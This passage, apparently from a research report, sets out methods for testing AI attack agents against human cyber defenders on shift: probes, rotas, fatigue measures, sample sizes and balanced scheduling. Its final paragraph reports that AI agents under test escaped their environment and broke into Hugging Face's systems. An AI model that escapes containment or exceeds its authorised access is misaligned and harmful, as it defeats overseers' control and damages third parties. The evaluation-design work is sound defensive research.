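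Artificial signals increase false alarms as well as detections, according to Sawyer and colleagues, who cite a 1984 paper by A. Craig. One would expect this if the signals make people readier to report. Suppose a defender catches 80% of critical signals and reports 1% of harmless alerts. If artificial signals lower the defender's threshold for reporting by 0.25 standard deviations while sensitivity stays the same, the detection rate rises to 86% and the false-alarm rate to 1.9%. A defender who judges 1,000 harmless alerts in a shift would then raise 19 false alarms instead of 10. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the team spends another hour and a half on false alarms.

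Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many real signals there are. With five critical signals in the shift, the defender would catch 4.3 on average instead of 4. Organisers might accept the additional investigations to avoid missing a single intrusion that could do serious damage, but those investigations could take people away from monitoring when the next attack arrives.

If the software in a trial notifies defenders as soon as they catch an artificial signal, the lack of a notification after they escalate another alert suggests that the alert was real. They would then watch more closely for the rest of the attack run. Delaying all feedback until the end of the shift prevents this, but probably makes the feedback less useful.

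A trial that copies an organisation's normal rota should include artificial signals only if the organisation already uses them. Trials that compare agents can add them freely, as long as every agent gets the same number and kind.

### AI-assisted triage

An AI triage assistant sorts alerts for a human defender. Whether it makes monitoring easier depends on which alerts it leaves for the person. The table uses invented counts for a shift with 1,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks. In each case with an assistant, the assistant closes 891 alerts as harmless, mistakenly including one from a real attack.

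| Arrangement | Alerts the defender judges | Real attacks among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Assistant passes on everything it doesn't close | 109 | 9 | 8.3% |
| Assistant also deals with eight obvious attacks itself | 101 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Defender checks the alerts the assistant closed | 891 | 1 | 0.1% |

An assistant that only removes harmless alerts should help the defender stay vigilant, because there are fewer events to judge and a larger share of them matter. If it also handles the obvious attacks, the defender has less work but sees only one attack all shift, probably a difficult one. Checking the alerts the assistant has closed is the worst of these jobs for vigilance, because the defender has almost as many alerts as before and is looking for a single mistake.

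An assistant that filters alerts can reduce defenders' workload without reducing the number of attacks they miss. A defender who catches 80% of attacks without help finds 8 out of 10. If the assistant forwards only 9 of those 10, the defender has to catch 89% of them to find the same 8. An evaluation that reports only how busy people felt could therefore favour an assistant that lowers the team's overall detection. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on automation when they are busy, so defenders would probably check an assistant least carefully during a surge of alerts.

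These predictions come from research on vigilance, and organisers would need to test them with their own assistant and defenders. In a trial of an AI attacker, organisers should keep the assistant's version and settings the same for every run, and record whether the assistant or a person closed each alert. If the assistant closes the only alert an attack causes, being rested doesn't improve a defender's chance of catching the attack.

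### Two rotas for an eight-hour trial

Suppose a trial runs from 14:00 to 22:00 and one person has to be monitoring at all times. For a comparison between agents, three defenders could rotate every 30 minutes. Each one monitors, then investigates, then rests before monitoring again:

| Time | Monitoring | Investigating | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00–14:30 | A | C | B |
| 14:30–15:00 | B | A | C |
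| 15:00–15:30 | C | B | A |
| 15:30–16:00 | A | C | B |

The pattern continues until 22:00. Defenders move straight from monitoring to investigation so they can follow up what they have just escalated. They always monitor after a rest, except for A at the start.

A trial that models a particular organisation should use that organisation's own rota. For example, one defender could monitor all evening, with breaks at 15:30–15:50, 17:30–18:10 and 20:00–20:20 while a colleague covers.

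| | Rested rota | Normal rota |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time on task | 30 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Monitoring per defender | 2.5 or 3 h | 6 h 40 min |
| Staff for one position | 3 people | 1 person, plus 80 min of cover |
| Changes of person at the screen | 15 | 6 |

The rested rota is expensive and unlike those in many real workplaces. A two-hour attack run that starts at 14:00 spans four watches and involves all three defenders, and no one can work on an investigation for more than half an hour before passing it on. With shorter runs, the result also depends heavily on who is monitoring. In the airport field study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined, so both agents need to face the same people equally often. The rota controls time on task but not time on shift.

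Under the normal rota, runs that start at different times aren't comparable. A defender who has been monitoring for 10 minutes when one run starts at 18:20 will have been monitoring for 100 minutes when another starts at 19:50. One defender's results may also reflect that person more than the organisation.

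## Measuring each defender's drift during the exercise

Organisers have to measure during the exercise whether each defender's detection changes, because a rota only sets how long each person watches. They have to do this without testing people so much that the tests change their detection.

### What each measure captures

The most direct measure is the probe, a harmless test signal that organisers insert among the ordinary alerts and for which they know the correct answer. The table compares it with five other measures.

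| Measure | What it captures | How often | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Hits, false alarms and response times on known cases | A few per watch | Adds alerts and makes signals more common |
| Time to open and close alerts | Speed and backlog | Every alert | None |
| Escalation accuracy | Judgement on the exercise's own alerts | Every alert whose cause is known | None |
| Short reaction-time test | Lapses | Before and after a watch | Takes several minutes |
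| Blink and eye measures | Possibly sleepiness | Continuously | Requires glasses or a camera |
| Fatigue rating | How tired the person feels | Before and after a watch | Takes a few seconds |

Alert software can record when each alert arrived, when the defender opened it and when they closed it. The wait before opening mostly reflects the backlog. The time from opening to closing is closer to the time spent judging the alert, although it also includes any breaks the defender takes while the alert is open.

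*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) used records like these to measure drift within individual readers. The study used the time of every decision seven readers made on more than 170,000 cases over four years, and counted any gap of over an hour as a break. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten (P = 0.004). This shows that readers became less ready to recall women, but not whether they missed more cancers.

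The share of escalations that turn out to be real is a poor measure of a defender's accuracy because it depends on how many critical signals occur. With 5 critical signals, a defender who catches 80% of them and escalates 1% of 1,000 harmless alerts makes 14 escalations, of which 4 (29%) are real. With 10 critical signals, the same defender makes 18 escalations, of which 8 (44%) are real. Organisers should therefore count hits and false alarms separately. Even then, real attacks usually produce too few critical signals to show a trend.

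A reaction-time test isolates lapses in attention well because it involves almost no judgement. But the standard version takes ten minutes, a third of a 30-minute rotation, and people may be able to rouse themselves for a short test even if they were inattentive during the watch before it.

The evidence for physiological measures is weak. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and 6 on a closed railway line. Each drove for 15 minutes, did a memory task for an hour, then drove for another 15 minutes. Average sleepiness on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the line. But blinks did not get longer, and drivers reacted faster to targets beside the track on the second drive (3.7 seconds against 4.5 in the simulator). They had already met such targets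 on the first drive, so practice may explain the improvement. Heart rate variability rose and breathing slowed, as predicted. None of the study's tests was statistically significant, but with so few drivers they could easily have missed a real change.

Equipment problems also limited blink data to 9 of the 14 simulator drivers and 3 of the 6 on the line, and drivers rated eye tracking the least comfortable of the sensors. In McIntire's cyber experiment, blinking and pupil size did change as detection fell. Eye measures may therefore be worth recording for research, but they are too uncertain to use in deciding whether a defender was fit to watch or whether an attack run should count.

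A prompt that only asks defenders to confirm they are awake can't replace a probe, because they may learn to answer it without being alert. Bosch and colleagues cite studies of similar devices on trains, in which drivers learned to respond automatically even when their vigilance had dropped.

### The Cyber Operations Stress Survey

NSA's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey* is a two-sided form. Before an operation, operators fill in the front with a name or participant number, the date, the time they arrived at the office, the date of their last operation and the type or goal of this one. They then rate their fatigue on a scale with seven labels, including "Okay, somewhat fresh" and "Moderately tired, let down", and their frustration from very low to very high. First-time participants also give their role, time in the job and other duties. Operators finish the front by entering the start time.

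The back of the form starts with the end time and a second fatigue rating. Operators then rate how mentally demanding, physically demanding and rushed the operation was, how successful they were, how frustrated they felt and how hard they had to work. These six ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire. The form ends with a rating of how well the team worked together, a question about whether the operator completed the objective, and space for comments.

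The main result is the change in each defender's fatigue rating, so a defender who answers 6 before a watch and 10 after it has a change of 4. Organisers can test the changes across a team with a paired test. Dykstra and Paul included the earlier ratings because some people arrive more tired than others, and because their pilot studies found high frustration that came from outside the operation.

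The recommended workload score is the plain average of the six ratings, reported alongside the individual ratings. On this form, a high success rating is good, but high ratings on the other five mean more strain, so organisers should reverse the success rating before averaging. The questionnaire has no threshold above which workload counts as too high, so a supervisor can't use it to determine when to relieve someone.

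The second fatigue question differs between two versions of the form, so its wording is worth checking before copying either one. In the appendix to Dykstra and Paul's paper, the question on both sides of the form is how tired the person is *before* the operation. In the version NSA published separately, the second question is about fatigue *after* the operation.

To adapt the form for defenders, organisers could replace "operation" with "watch" and add questions about when the person woke and how long they slept. Filling in the whole form for every 30-minute watch would soon annoy people, so it would be enough to complete it at the start and end of the shift and answer only the fatigue question between watches. A question about caffeine is probably unnecessary, since Dykstra and Paul tried one in a pilot and dropped it after finding no clear correlation.

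They also found no significant differences in ratings between their four sites, and treat this as evidence that the survey is reliable. But measuring an individual's drift requires a rating of 10 to mean the same thing when one person gives it on Monday and again on Thursday, and similar site averages don't show that it does.

### Building the probes

Critical probes imitate the traces of an intrusion, and harmless probes imitate legitimate activity that resembles one. Both probes in a pair might show an administrator's account running a script on a file server. In the harmless version, the script runs from the administrator's own computer and matches a scheduled maintenance job. In the critical version, it runs from a receptionist's computer and matches no job. Organisers also need to create the log entries that would accompany each event, or a defender who investigates the alert will find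 no record of the activity.

A trial without harmless probes can measure defenders' hits but may not be able to measure their caution. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*) analysed 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 airport screeners over four years. They could not calculate a false-alarm rate because the system recorded only the number of other bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

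Probes in the early and late parts of a shift should be equally difficult. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* measures the difficulty of an artificial threat by how often screeners missed it in a year of normal work. Each threat had appeared at least 29 times, and 376 times on average. Piloting cyber probes on people outside the trial is unlikely to produce that many responses per probe. If 30 people judge a probe and 20% miss it, the standard error of the miss rate is about 7 percentage points, so two probes with the same pilot score could differ considerably in difficulty.

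Organisers can reduce this problem by giving each probe early to half of the defenders and late to the other half, so that differences in difficulty cancel out across the team. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a similar laboratory study, in which researchers divided 864 X-ray images into 12 blocks and varied the order of the blocks between screeners. They scored only the first 24 images in each block, which everyone had time to finish, so fast and slow screeners were compared on the same images.

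Probes should also arrive at unpredictable times. Sending one critical and one harmless probe at random moments in every hour would spread them evenly over the shift. A gap of at least five minutes between them makes it less likely that a single lapse will cause two errors. The schedule should stay the same during attack runs, because a defender who noticed the probes had stopped could guess that a run was under way.

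Defenders should get used to the probe rate before the trial. In the laboratory study that Buser describes, false alarms rose after the first 20 minutes when half of the images contained a threat and fell when one in eight did, even though the researchers had told screeners what to expect. People seem to learn how often signals appear through experience, so introducing probes on the first day of a trial could cause the kind of drift the probes are supposed to measure.

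With both kinds of probe, organisers can calculate d' and c for each period. Suppose a team reports 80% of critical probes and 20% of harmless ones early in the shift, and 69% and 12% later. Sensitivity (d') stays at about 1.7 while c rises from 0 to 0.34, so the team has become more cautious about reporting. Here d' measures how well defenders separate attacks from close look-alikes, and it would be higher for ordinary alerts.

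Small changes in d' are hard to interpret if the two evidence curves differ in width. Buser estimated that in X-ray screening the curve for harmless items is 0.65 times as wide as the curve for threats. If the same held for defenders, someone who became stricter with no loss of ability could go from 80% hits and 10% false alarms to 73% and 5%. Calculated with the usual formula, d' would rise from 2.12 to about 2.25.

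### How many probes it takes

For a comparison of two detection rates, the number of critical probes needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.69:

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.214) / 0.0121 ≈ 240

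Detecting a change in the false alarm rate can require far more events. Showing that the rate fell from 1% to 0.4% would take about 3,000 harmless events in each period. If harmless probes are difficult enough that defenders report 20% of them at first and 12% later, roughly 300 per period would be enough.

Giving one defender 240 critical probes in each half of a shift would drastically change the job. In a shift with 1,000 harmless alerts and 5 critical signals, adding 480 critical probes would raise the share of events that are critical from 0.5% to 33%. When signals are common, people detect a larger share of them. In the simulated video surveillance described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when they were more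 frequent.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 artificial threats per airport screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A hundred probes can therefore help to tell a strong screener from a weak one, but they don't show whether either got worse during the afternoon. The number needed grew from 93 to 189 over the four years as hit rates rose and screeners' scores became more alike, which is a reason to avoid easy probes.

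*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* reports even higher reliability, 0.96 with rising difficulty and 0.85 with constant difficulty. These figures come from comparing odd and even minutes of the group's average curve. They show that the average changed smoothly, but do not measure how repeatable one participant's score was.

The practical solution is to pool probes across people and sessions. With one critical and one harmless probe an hour, a defender gets four of each type per half of an eight-hour shift. Twelve defenders working five shifts each would supply 240 critical probes per half. The probes would still be somewhat obtrusive, because they would raise the share of critical events from 0.5% to 1.3%.

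The calculation also assumes that every defender's detection rate falls by the same amount. If the true falls vary between defenders with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of finding an average fall of 11 points drops from 80% to about 61%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 19 defenders with the same number of probes each. Adding defenders helps more than adding probes per defender, because extra probes don't make a small team more representative.

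Estimates for individuals remain very imprecise. After five shifts, each defender has received 20 critical probes per half, so the 95% margin of error on their change in detection is about 27 points either way. A better estimate combines the defender's own change with the team's:

estimated fall = team average + w × (own fall − team average)

The weight w is the variance of true falls between people divided by the sum of that variance and the individual's sampling variance. With the figures above, w is about 0.35. If the team's detection fell by 11 points and one defender's by 30, the best estimate of that defender's true fall is about 18 points. A supervisor who treated the raw 30 points as the true fall would mostly be reacting to chance.

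### Separating fatigue from practice

Defenders learn the tools and the network during an exercise, which can hide a decline. In the invented figures below, fatigue lowers detection by 11 points every day, while practice raises it by less each day than the day before.

| Day | Rested, at start | Gain from practice | Loss from fatigue | End of shift | Change over shift | Rested, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
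| 1 | 70% | +10 | −11 | 69% | −1 | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | +5 | −11 | 74% | −6 | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | +2 | −11 | 76% | −9 | 87% |

Fatigue is the same on all three days. Each day, detection is 11 points lower at the end of the shift than in the next day's rested session, when the tiredness has gone but the benefit of practice remains. The change in detection over each shift makes fatigue seem negligible on the first day and much worse by the third, because learning slows and offsets less of the fatigue.

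This comparison assumes that sleep removes the fatigue completely and that people neither learn nor forget anything overnight. It also compares an evening with a morning. In a cleaner version, two groups would complete the same number of hours on the range, but one would finish the day before, return rested, and face the same probes at the hour when the other group was ending its shift.

Such opposing trends appear in real work. In the airport field study of longer watches, Buser reports that the hit rate rose over the four months, even though it fell within sessions when screeners were busy. *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye* found that, of all its performance measures, reaction time was the most likely to improve across repeated sessions. A defender whose reaction times hold steady over a week may therefore be getting more tired, with practice offsetting the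 decline.

### Signs that a measure is misleading

Defenders may recognise the probes as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 artificial threat images and judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object. They judged 34% unrealistic if images with unlikely scenarios are included. When asked a general question, they said only 14% seemed artificial. People who review cyber probes before a trial should therefore look for specific faults, such as missing log entries or an account that nobody in the simulated company uses.

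If defenders catch probes faster or more often than attack events of similar difficulty during the trial, the probes may be a poor measure of how well they detect attacks. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues caught 79% of real prohibited items in covert tests, a lower rate than for artificial threats. Those who caught more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests, so the artificial threats were still informative. But the hit rate for artificial threats rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise repeated images. In a trial, growing familiarity with the probes could hide a defender's fatigue.

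Alerts can also become harder as the day goes on, for example if scripted users begin unusual tasks in the afternoon. If detection falls on the exercise's own alerts but not on matched probes, harder alerts are a more likely cause than fatigue. Organisers can check by saving the alerts and asking rested people to judge them later in random order. If the rested people also do worse on the afternoon alerts, the fall in detection is at least partly due to the alerts.

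Tired people may stay accurate by working more slowly. Their hit rate on probes then looks steady while alerts take longer to close and the queue grows. Suppose 125 alerts arrive each hour. A defender who takes 25 seconds per alert can keep up, but at 32 seconds the queue grows by 12 or 13 an hour. After four hours, about 50 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits nearly 27 minutes before the defender opens it.

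A strict deadline for answering probes would count some of these delays as misses, and having no deadline would hide them. Recording both the final answer and the response time avoids both problems. Faster work doesn't necessarily mean a defender is alert, since the mammogram readers in the larger English study sped up while becoming more reluctant to recall women. If a defender closes alerts faster late in the shift, their answers to the harmless probes help show whether practice or a similar reluctance is responsible.

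## Timing AI attack runs within a shift

Changes in defenders over the day distort a comparison of two AI agents only if the agents attack at different times of day. Organisers can't stop defenders from tiring, but they can choose when each run starts.

### What existing trials did about timing

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested an AI agent against human defenders on shift and varied the hour its runs began. Few have used human defenders. *ZERO-APT* (2026) notes that researchers usually test AI attackers on static targets that neither detect nor respond to them, and its own defender is a language model.

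The closest thing to such a trial is an engagement that Armadin (2026), which sells AI-run attack tests, announced in August. Its agents attacked a large institution's live systems for three days. TENEX.ai, which monitors networks for its customers, handled the 101,169 alerts, about 23 a minute, with a mix of AI tools and human analysts, who escalated on their own judgement. People in Sawyer and colleagues' pilot test could not cope with 24 events a minute, so software must have done most of the sorting. The announcement is marketing for both companies and doesn't describe the analysts' shifts. The attack was also continuous, so it couldn't compare different start times. But because it ran day and night, the companies' logs might show whether analysts escalated more slowly at night.

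In their range experiment, Nyberg and colleagues deliberately varied whether simulated office workers were active, which of two strategies the attacker followed, and which machines were on the network, but not the hour of the run. Their human operators avoided false alerts better than any other defenders, a result that could easily depend on how long an operator has been watching.

The big military exercises have many defenders but no AI attackers. *‘There is real pressure’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some 1,800 people took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 over seven days, with human hackers as the red team. *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (HeadTopics, 2026) quotes a lead planner confirming that the exercise does not currently use AI. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, written from a supplier's point of view, describes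 the UK's Defence Cyber Marvel, which ran for five days in February with up to 40 teams, some defending from home and others from overseas. An attack launched at 09:00 in London would reach a team in Singapore at 17:00 local time, so teams attacked at the same moment can differ in how tired they are.

| Test | Attacker | Defenders | Length | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadin | AI agents | Analysts with AI tools | 3 days | One continuous attack |
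| Nyberg and colleagues | Automated attacker | Five people, plus software | 2 hours per run | Not among the factors varied |
| *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* | AI agents and human testers | IT staff who knew about the test | Up to 10 hours' work over 4 days | No test of detection |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | AI agent | AI agent | About 4 to 12 hours to compromise one network | Defender started 30 minutes early on one platform |
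| Cyber Coalition 2026 | People | National teams | 7 days | No AI attacker |
| Defence Cyber Marvel 2026 | People | Up to 40 teams | 5 days | Teams in several time zones |

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gave its AI defender a 30-minute head start, which the defender used to explore and harden the network. This is worth adapting for human defenders. If they always began their watch 30 minutes before a run, they would be equally far into the watch when each run started, which would remove one source of variation between runs.

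### How long a run lasts

AISI's cyber ranges are the best-known tests of AI attackers, but the results don't translate directly into hours. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI ran agents on two ranges, each a small, undefended company network to which the attacker already had access. It limited each run to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

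"The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take people around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An AI agent might finish much sooner or run for longer.

The length of a run depends on the agent's speed as well as its token limit. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens a second, an agent would need almost 28 hours to use 100 million tokens, while at 5,000 a second it would need less than six. If organisers gave both agents the same token limit and start time, the slower one could still be attacking at the end of the defenders' shift. Organisers therefore also need to set a limit in hours and record when each run actually ended.

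AISI is adding active cyber defences to its ranges. If it uses human defenders for any of these defences, it will have to schedule its runs around their hours too.

### Minutes, hours and more than one shift

A run that lasts minutes usually tests one defender in one state of alertness. A defender who has just come back from a break is rested for the whole run, and a lapse in attention may outlast the run. Backlogs also strongly affect short runs. When a new alert waits 27 minutes in the queue, as in the earlier example of a slow defender, a 20-minute run ends before anyone opens its first alert. Under the rule that a report must come before the run stops, the defender would miss that run however alert they were. Organisers can avoid this by also recording reports made in a fixed period after each run, such as the next two hours.

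For longer runs it is easier to think in terms of the detection hazard, which is the chance per hour that a run not yet caught is caught. Suppose that in an eight-hour shift the hazard is 30% in each of the first four hours and 25% in each of the last four. Suppose also that the next shift starts out just as fresh and that nothing gets lost when it takes over. The share of runs caught would then be:

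| Length of run | Starts with the shift | Starts halfway through | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 4 hours | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| 8 hours | 92% | 92% | 0 points |

A four-hour run that starts with the shift has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of escaping. As runs get longer, the gap between early and late starts widens at first because late starts face the lower hazard for more hours. The gap closes at eight hours because every run then faces fresh defenders for four hours and tired ones for four, in either order.

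The start time can still affect how quickly defenders catch an eight-hour run. Half of the runs that start with the shift are caught within 1 hour 57 minutes, and half of those that start midway through it are caught within 2 hours 25 minutes. An attacker could do a lot of damage in the extra 28 minutes, so a trial of long runs should report detection times as well as the share caught.

The table also shows that speed can make an agent look stealthier than it is. An agent that reaches its goal in one hour escapes 70% of the time, while an equally stealthy one that takes four hours escapes only 24% of the time. This difference matters to defenders, but it comes from speed, not from how well the agent hides. Reporting the hazard alongside the share caught separates the effect of speed from that of stealth.

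Attack runs longer than a shift involve at least two teams, so the result also depends on what one team tells the next. They can also outlast the defence. In one experiment in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacking agent broke through the network's gateway only after the AI defender's session had ended. Scoring this as a detection failure would be misleading, since no defender was active.

### When the model and the hour coincide

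If a laboratory always runs model A in the morning, when defenders catch 80% of attacks, and an equally good model B in the afternoon, when they catch 69%, B will appear 11 points better. This is the same false advantage the late attacker had in the earlier example. More runs would only make the wrong number more precise, and statistical adjustment can't correct it because there are no afternoon runs of A to compare with B's.

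The schedule can also exaggerate or reverse a real difference between models. Suppose defenders catch B's runs four percentage points less often than A's at any given hour, 76% of them early and 65% late. The schedule above would then produce a gap of 15 points. With the schedule reversed, defenders would catch 69% of A's runs and 76% of B's, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that A was stealthier. If each model runs equally often at both hours, the averages are 74.5% for A and 70.5% for B, which gives the correct difference of four points.

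Tossing a coin to choose between two hours for each run evens out over many runs, but it can leave a small trial unbalanced. If a model has eight runs, there is a 29% chance that six or more of them fall at the same hour. It is better to balance the hours first and then randomise whatever is left.

The schedule below does this for two models and four teams, all working from 09:00 to 17:00. A dash means no run.

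| Day | Start | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | A | B | – | – |
| 1 | 15:00 | – | – | B | A |
| 2 | 10:00 | B | A | – | – |
| 2 | 15:00 | A | B | – | – |
| 3 | 10:00 | – | – | A | B |
| 3 | 15:00 | B | A | – | – |
| 4 | 10:00 | – | – | B | A |
| 4 | 15:00 | – | – | A | B |

Every team defends against models A and B once each in the morning and once each in the afternoon, so differences in team skill don't favour either model. Because both models also run every morning and every afternoon, whatever defenders learn from one day to the next affects both models' results about equally.

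The schedule includes quiet periods so that defenders can't use the morning to predict whether an attack will come in the afternoon. A team has a run on half of the afternoons that follow a morning attack and on half of those that follow a quiet morning. If each team had exactly one run a day, a team that noticed the pattern would know after a quiet morning that an attack was coming that afternoon. It would then watch more closely and report more readily, which could hide the effect of fatigue.

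Organisers should draw lots to decide which model is A, which team gets which column, and the order of the four days. They should also shift each start by a random amount, say up to half an hour, using the same shift for both runs in the same row. The teams must not compare notes, and each needs its own copy of the network. Sixteen runs would be too few to measure an 11-point difference reliably, so a real trial would repeat the block several times with a new draw each time.

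Balancing works well only if running later in the shift affects both models equally. If tired defenders still notice A's noisy traces but miss B's faint ones, the average gap understates B's advantage late in the day and overstates it early on. The results should therefore include each model's performance at each hour as well as the average.

### What else changes with the clock

Balancing the hours makes the comparison between models fair. It doesn't show why defenders do worse late in the day, if they do, because several things besides tiredness change between 10:00 and 15:00.

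Alert volume is probably the most important factor, given how much the pace of events affected detection in Sawyer and colleagues' experiment. Scripted users can follow any timetable, so organisers could run the busy morning pattern in the afternoon on half of the days and the quiet pattern on the other half. If detection varies with the activity pattern rather than the time of day, workload is the likely cause.

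Staffing also changes during a shift. Colleagues go to lunch, supervisors leave early, and whoever has the authority to disconnect a server may be in a meeting. A defender who spots an intrusion at 16:50 might leave it for the next shift because nobody is left to ask. Organisers should keep staffing and access to approvals the same at both start times, unless they want to simulate an organisation where these vary.

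Defenders also remember evidence from earlier runs. If model A attacks in the morning and leaves behind a strange account, defenders may already be suspicious when model B attacks in the afternoon, even if restoring the machines has removed the account. Using different addresses and account names in each run helps, as does the schedule above, in which A precedes B on the same day as often as B precedes A.

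### A simulated defender that can't get tired

Late attacks can be harder to catch even for a defender that cannot tire. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2012), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, built such a defender in software. It processed 25 network events, eight of which were threats. The threats came first in one version and last in the other.

The simulated defender judges each new event by recalling a similar one from memory and assuming that the new event is the same kind, threat or harmless. Which memory comes to mind depends on its activation:

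activation = ln Σ (t − tᵢ)^(−0.5) − mismatch + noise

Here t is the number of the current event and tᵢ is the number of an earlier event at which the defender used that memory. More recent or more frequent use raises activation. Mismatch measures how much the memory differs from the new event in four features, such as whether the detection software raised an alert. The noise is random.

For example, suppose a defender used a harmless memory for each of the last four events and last used a threat memory 16 events ago. The use terms are ln(1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50) = 1.02 for the harmless memory and ln(0.25) = −1.39 for the threat memory. A real threat then arrives that matches the threat memory perfectly and differs from the harmless one in two features, each of which lowers the harmless memory's activation by 1. The harmless memory still has the higher activation (−0.98 against −1.39) because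 the long quiet stretch made harmless events easier to recall, so the defender will usually judge the threat to be harmless.

Dutt and colleagues ran 500 simulations with four types of defender, whose memories contained either 90% or 10% threats and who declared an attack after either one or seven suspicious events. On average, the defenders declared an attack in 60.7% of the sequences with early threats and 50.6% of those with late threats. This 10-point gap, which was not caused by tiredness, is almost as large as the 11-point fall in Sawyer and colleagues' experiment.

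Memory is only part of the explanation. The researchers counted a sequence as caught if the defender declared an attack at any time before the last event, even if no threat had arrived yet. With late threats, defenders with mostly threat memories declared an attack after an average of 10% of the threats, which is less than one of the eight, so many of their successes were false alarms. If a trial required defenders to report something the attacker had actually done, the figure would be below 50.6%.

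The same early stopping explains some extreme sensitivity scores (d'). For defenders with mostly threat memories, d' was 2.26 or 2.71 when threats came early, depending on how readily they declared an attack, and −2.63 when threats came late. The negative score arose because these defenders raised many false alarms and then stopped before they had much chance of a hit, though a score that low would normally indicate someone who misclassifies nearly everything. For defenders with mostly harmless memories, d' was close to zero whether threats came early or late.

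The simulated defenders' memories also mattered far more than the timing of the threats. Those with mostly threat memories declared an attack in 97% of sequences, compared with 17% for the others. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions still need to be tested on people. The simulation shows how memory could produce a late decline, but not how large the decline would be in a real team.

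To investigate the cause of a late decline, organisers could bring in rested defenders at 14:00 and have them work through a sample of the day's harmless alerts before the 15:00 run. If they miss as many attacks as colleagues on shift since 09:00, memory or expectation is a more likely explanation than tiredness. If they miss far fewer, tiredness becomes more plausible.

### When real attacks arrive

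Splitting runs evenly between morning and afternoon is right for comparing models, but real attackers don't divide their time evenly. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, outside the victim's business hours. They also carried out 78.85% of data thefts outside those hours.

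These figures are less dramatic than they look because Sophos describes normal hours as 08:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday, which is only 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Attacks spread evenly across the week would fall outside those hours 70% of the time. The ransomware figure is 18 points above that, and the data theft figure is 9 points above. The 321 cases with a known start time are stronger evidence of a preference. In 37.1% of them the attack began between 23:00 and 03:00, more than twice the 16.7% expected by chance.

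Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) connects the timing to reduced staffing. That is plausible, but the cases don't show that defenders on duty at night detected less. They also come mostly from small organisations (84% had fewer than 1,000 employees), many of which may have had nobody watching.

The ransomware figure also describes the end of an intrusion, not its start. The median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. Data thefts happened about 79 hours after the start and less than two hours before detection, which suggests that victims often noticed an attack only once it reached its final, most visible stage. The same could happen in a trial. If two agents start at 10:00 and one reaches its most visible step at noon and the other at 16:30, the defenders will be four and a half hours further into their shift when the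 second agent is easiest to notice. Organisers should therefore log the times of an agent's main steps as well as its start.

An organisation can estimate how often it would catch real attacks by weighting the trial results according to when those attacks are likely to come. If defenders catch 80% of attacks in business hours and 69% outside them, and 88% of real attacks come outside business hours, the overall rate would be about 70%, compared with 74.5% for an even split. The trial only needs to include some attacks in each period, not the same 88% share, because the averages can be weighted afterwards.

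The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is one example of how long an AI attack can last outside a laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI dates the compromise to between Saturday 11 and Monday 13 July. The agents went from a first foothold to wide access in under 13 hours, longer than most shifts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days for the whole episode. A security team working eight-hour shifts would have changed shifts 13 times in that period.

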